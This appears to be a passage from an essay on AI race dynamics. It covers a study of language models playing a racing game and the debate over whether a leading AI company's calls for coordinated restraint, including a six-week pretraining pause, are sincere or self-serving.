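In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models from seven sources play the race in August, in groups of two to five. They first tested whether the models understood the game. A model could often recite the rules but still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Giving models the correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

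The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Even two with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react quite differently to their position and to their opponents. In races with three to five players, the link between rank and unsafe play depended on the model and on the personality the experimenters had assigned it. Larger groups were not consistently safer or less safe than smaller ones.

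The effect of group size is hard to interpret because group size also changes the payoffs. When everyone is safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a pair but loses 0.2 in a group of five. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The results are a reason to be wary of using language models as stand-ins for executives, and they don't settle whether companies that are behind race harder.

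### Two readings of a leader's call for restraint

When the leading company asks everyone to slow down, its rivals may suspect that it wants to keep its lead. Fudan University's centre for AI governance describes Anthropic's appeals as part of a safety narrative that reinforces its market position, and calls the company's early work for the American military another part of the strategy. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

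Amodei's own words lend this some support. In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, and it is reassuring to an American leader, but to a trailing company it describes the truce in which restraint is worth 4 to the leader and 2 to everyone behind. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to hold back competitors.

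On the other reading, only a leader's offer matters much, because a leader that pauses gives everyone time, while a laggard that pauses alone does not slow the frontier. Amodei similarly argues that his "race to the top", in which rivals copy the practices that win Anthropic its recruits, works best for the leading company because it can pull the others up more strongly. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence others by example, though less strongly.

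Mowshowitz (2026) responds to both admissions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a company that can set an example from second place need not race for first, and that racing induces others to race. He accepts that the influence through recruits is real, though he suspects some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A rival has followed Anthropic in at least one case. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators, though its safety troubles that summer gave it other reasons to do so.

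A leader may also keep going because it trusts itself more than its rivals. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests how Anthropic might reason this way. If it thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The commenter thinks this makes it rational for Anthropic to want everyone to slow down, itself included, but not to stop alone. But a rival with the same opinion of itself would reason the same way, and each company would see its own lead as a safety measure.

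A leading company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its requests. The six-week training delay is substantial if the lead is only a few months, and the same reader notes that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work. Another reader asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have spent the six weeks refining the results anyway. Outsiders can't yet rule that out. Someone else replied that a sham pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower.

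A selfish leader isn't necessarily a bad partner under a matching clause, though. If joint restraint really is worth 4 to the leader, it has good reason to keep its side of the bargain, and rivals can rely on that without trusting its motives. If the leader is calling for restraint out of self-interest, the bigger worry is that the laggard has less to lose should the truce fail. A leader that wanted its call for restraint to succeed would therefore offer its rivals something, such as its safety research or a form of restraint that lets them narrow the gap.

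This is hardest to do with China. Amodei's plan combines safety cooperation with continued controls on exports to China, so a Chinese company would be agreeing to slow down while still short of advanced chips. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development before negotiating, partly to show China that it was serious. That would put some of the American lead at risk before China had promised anything, which might make it more persuasive than an offer that risked nothing.
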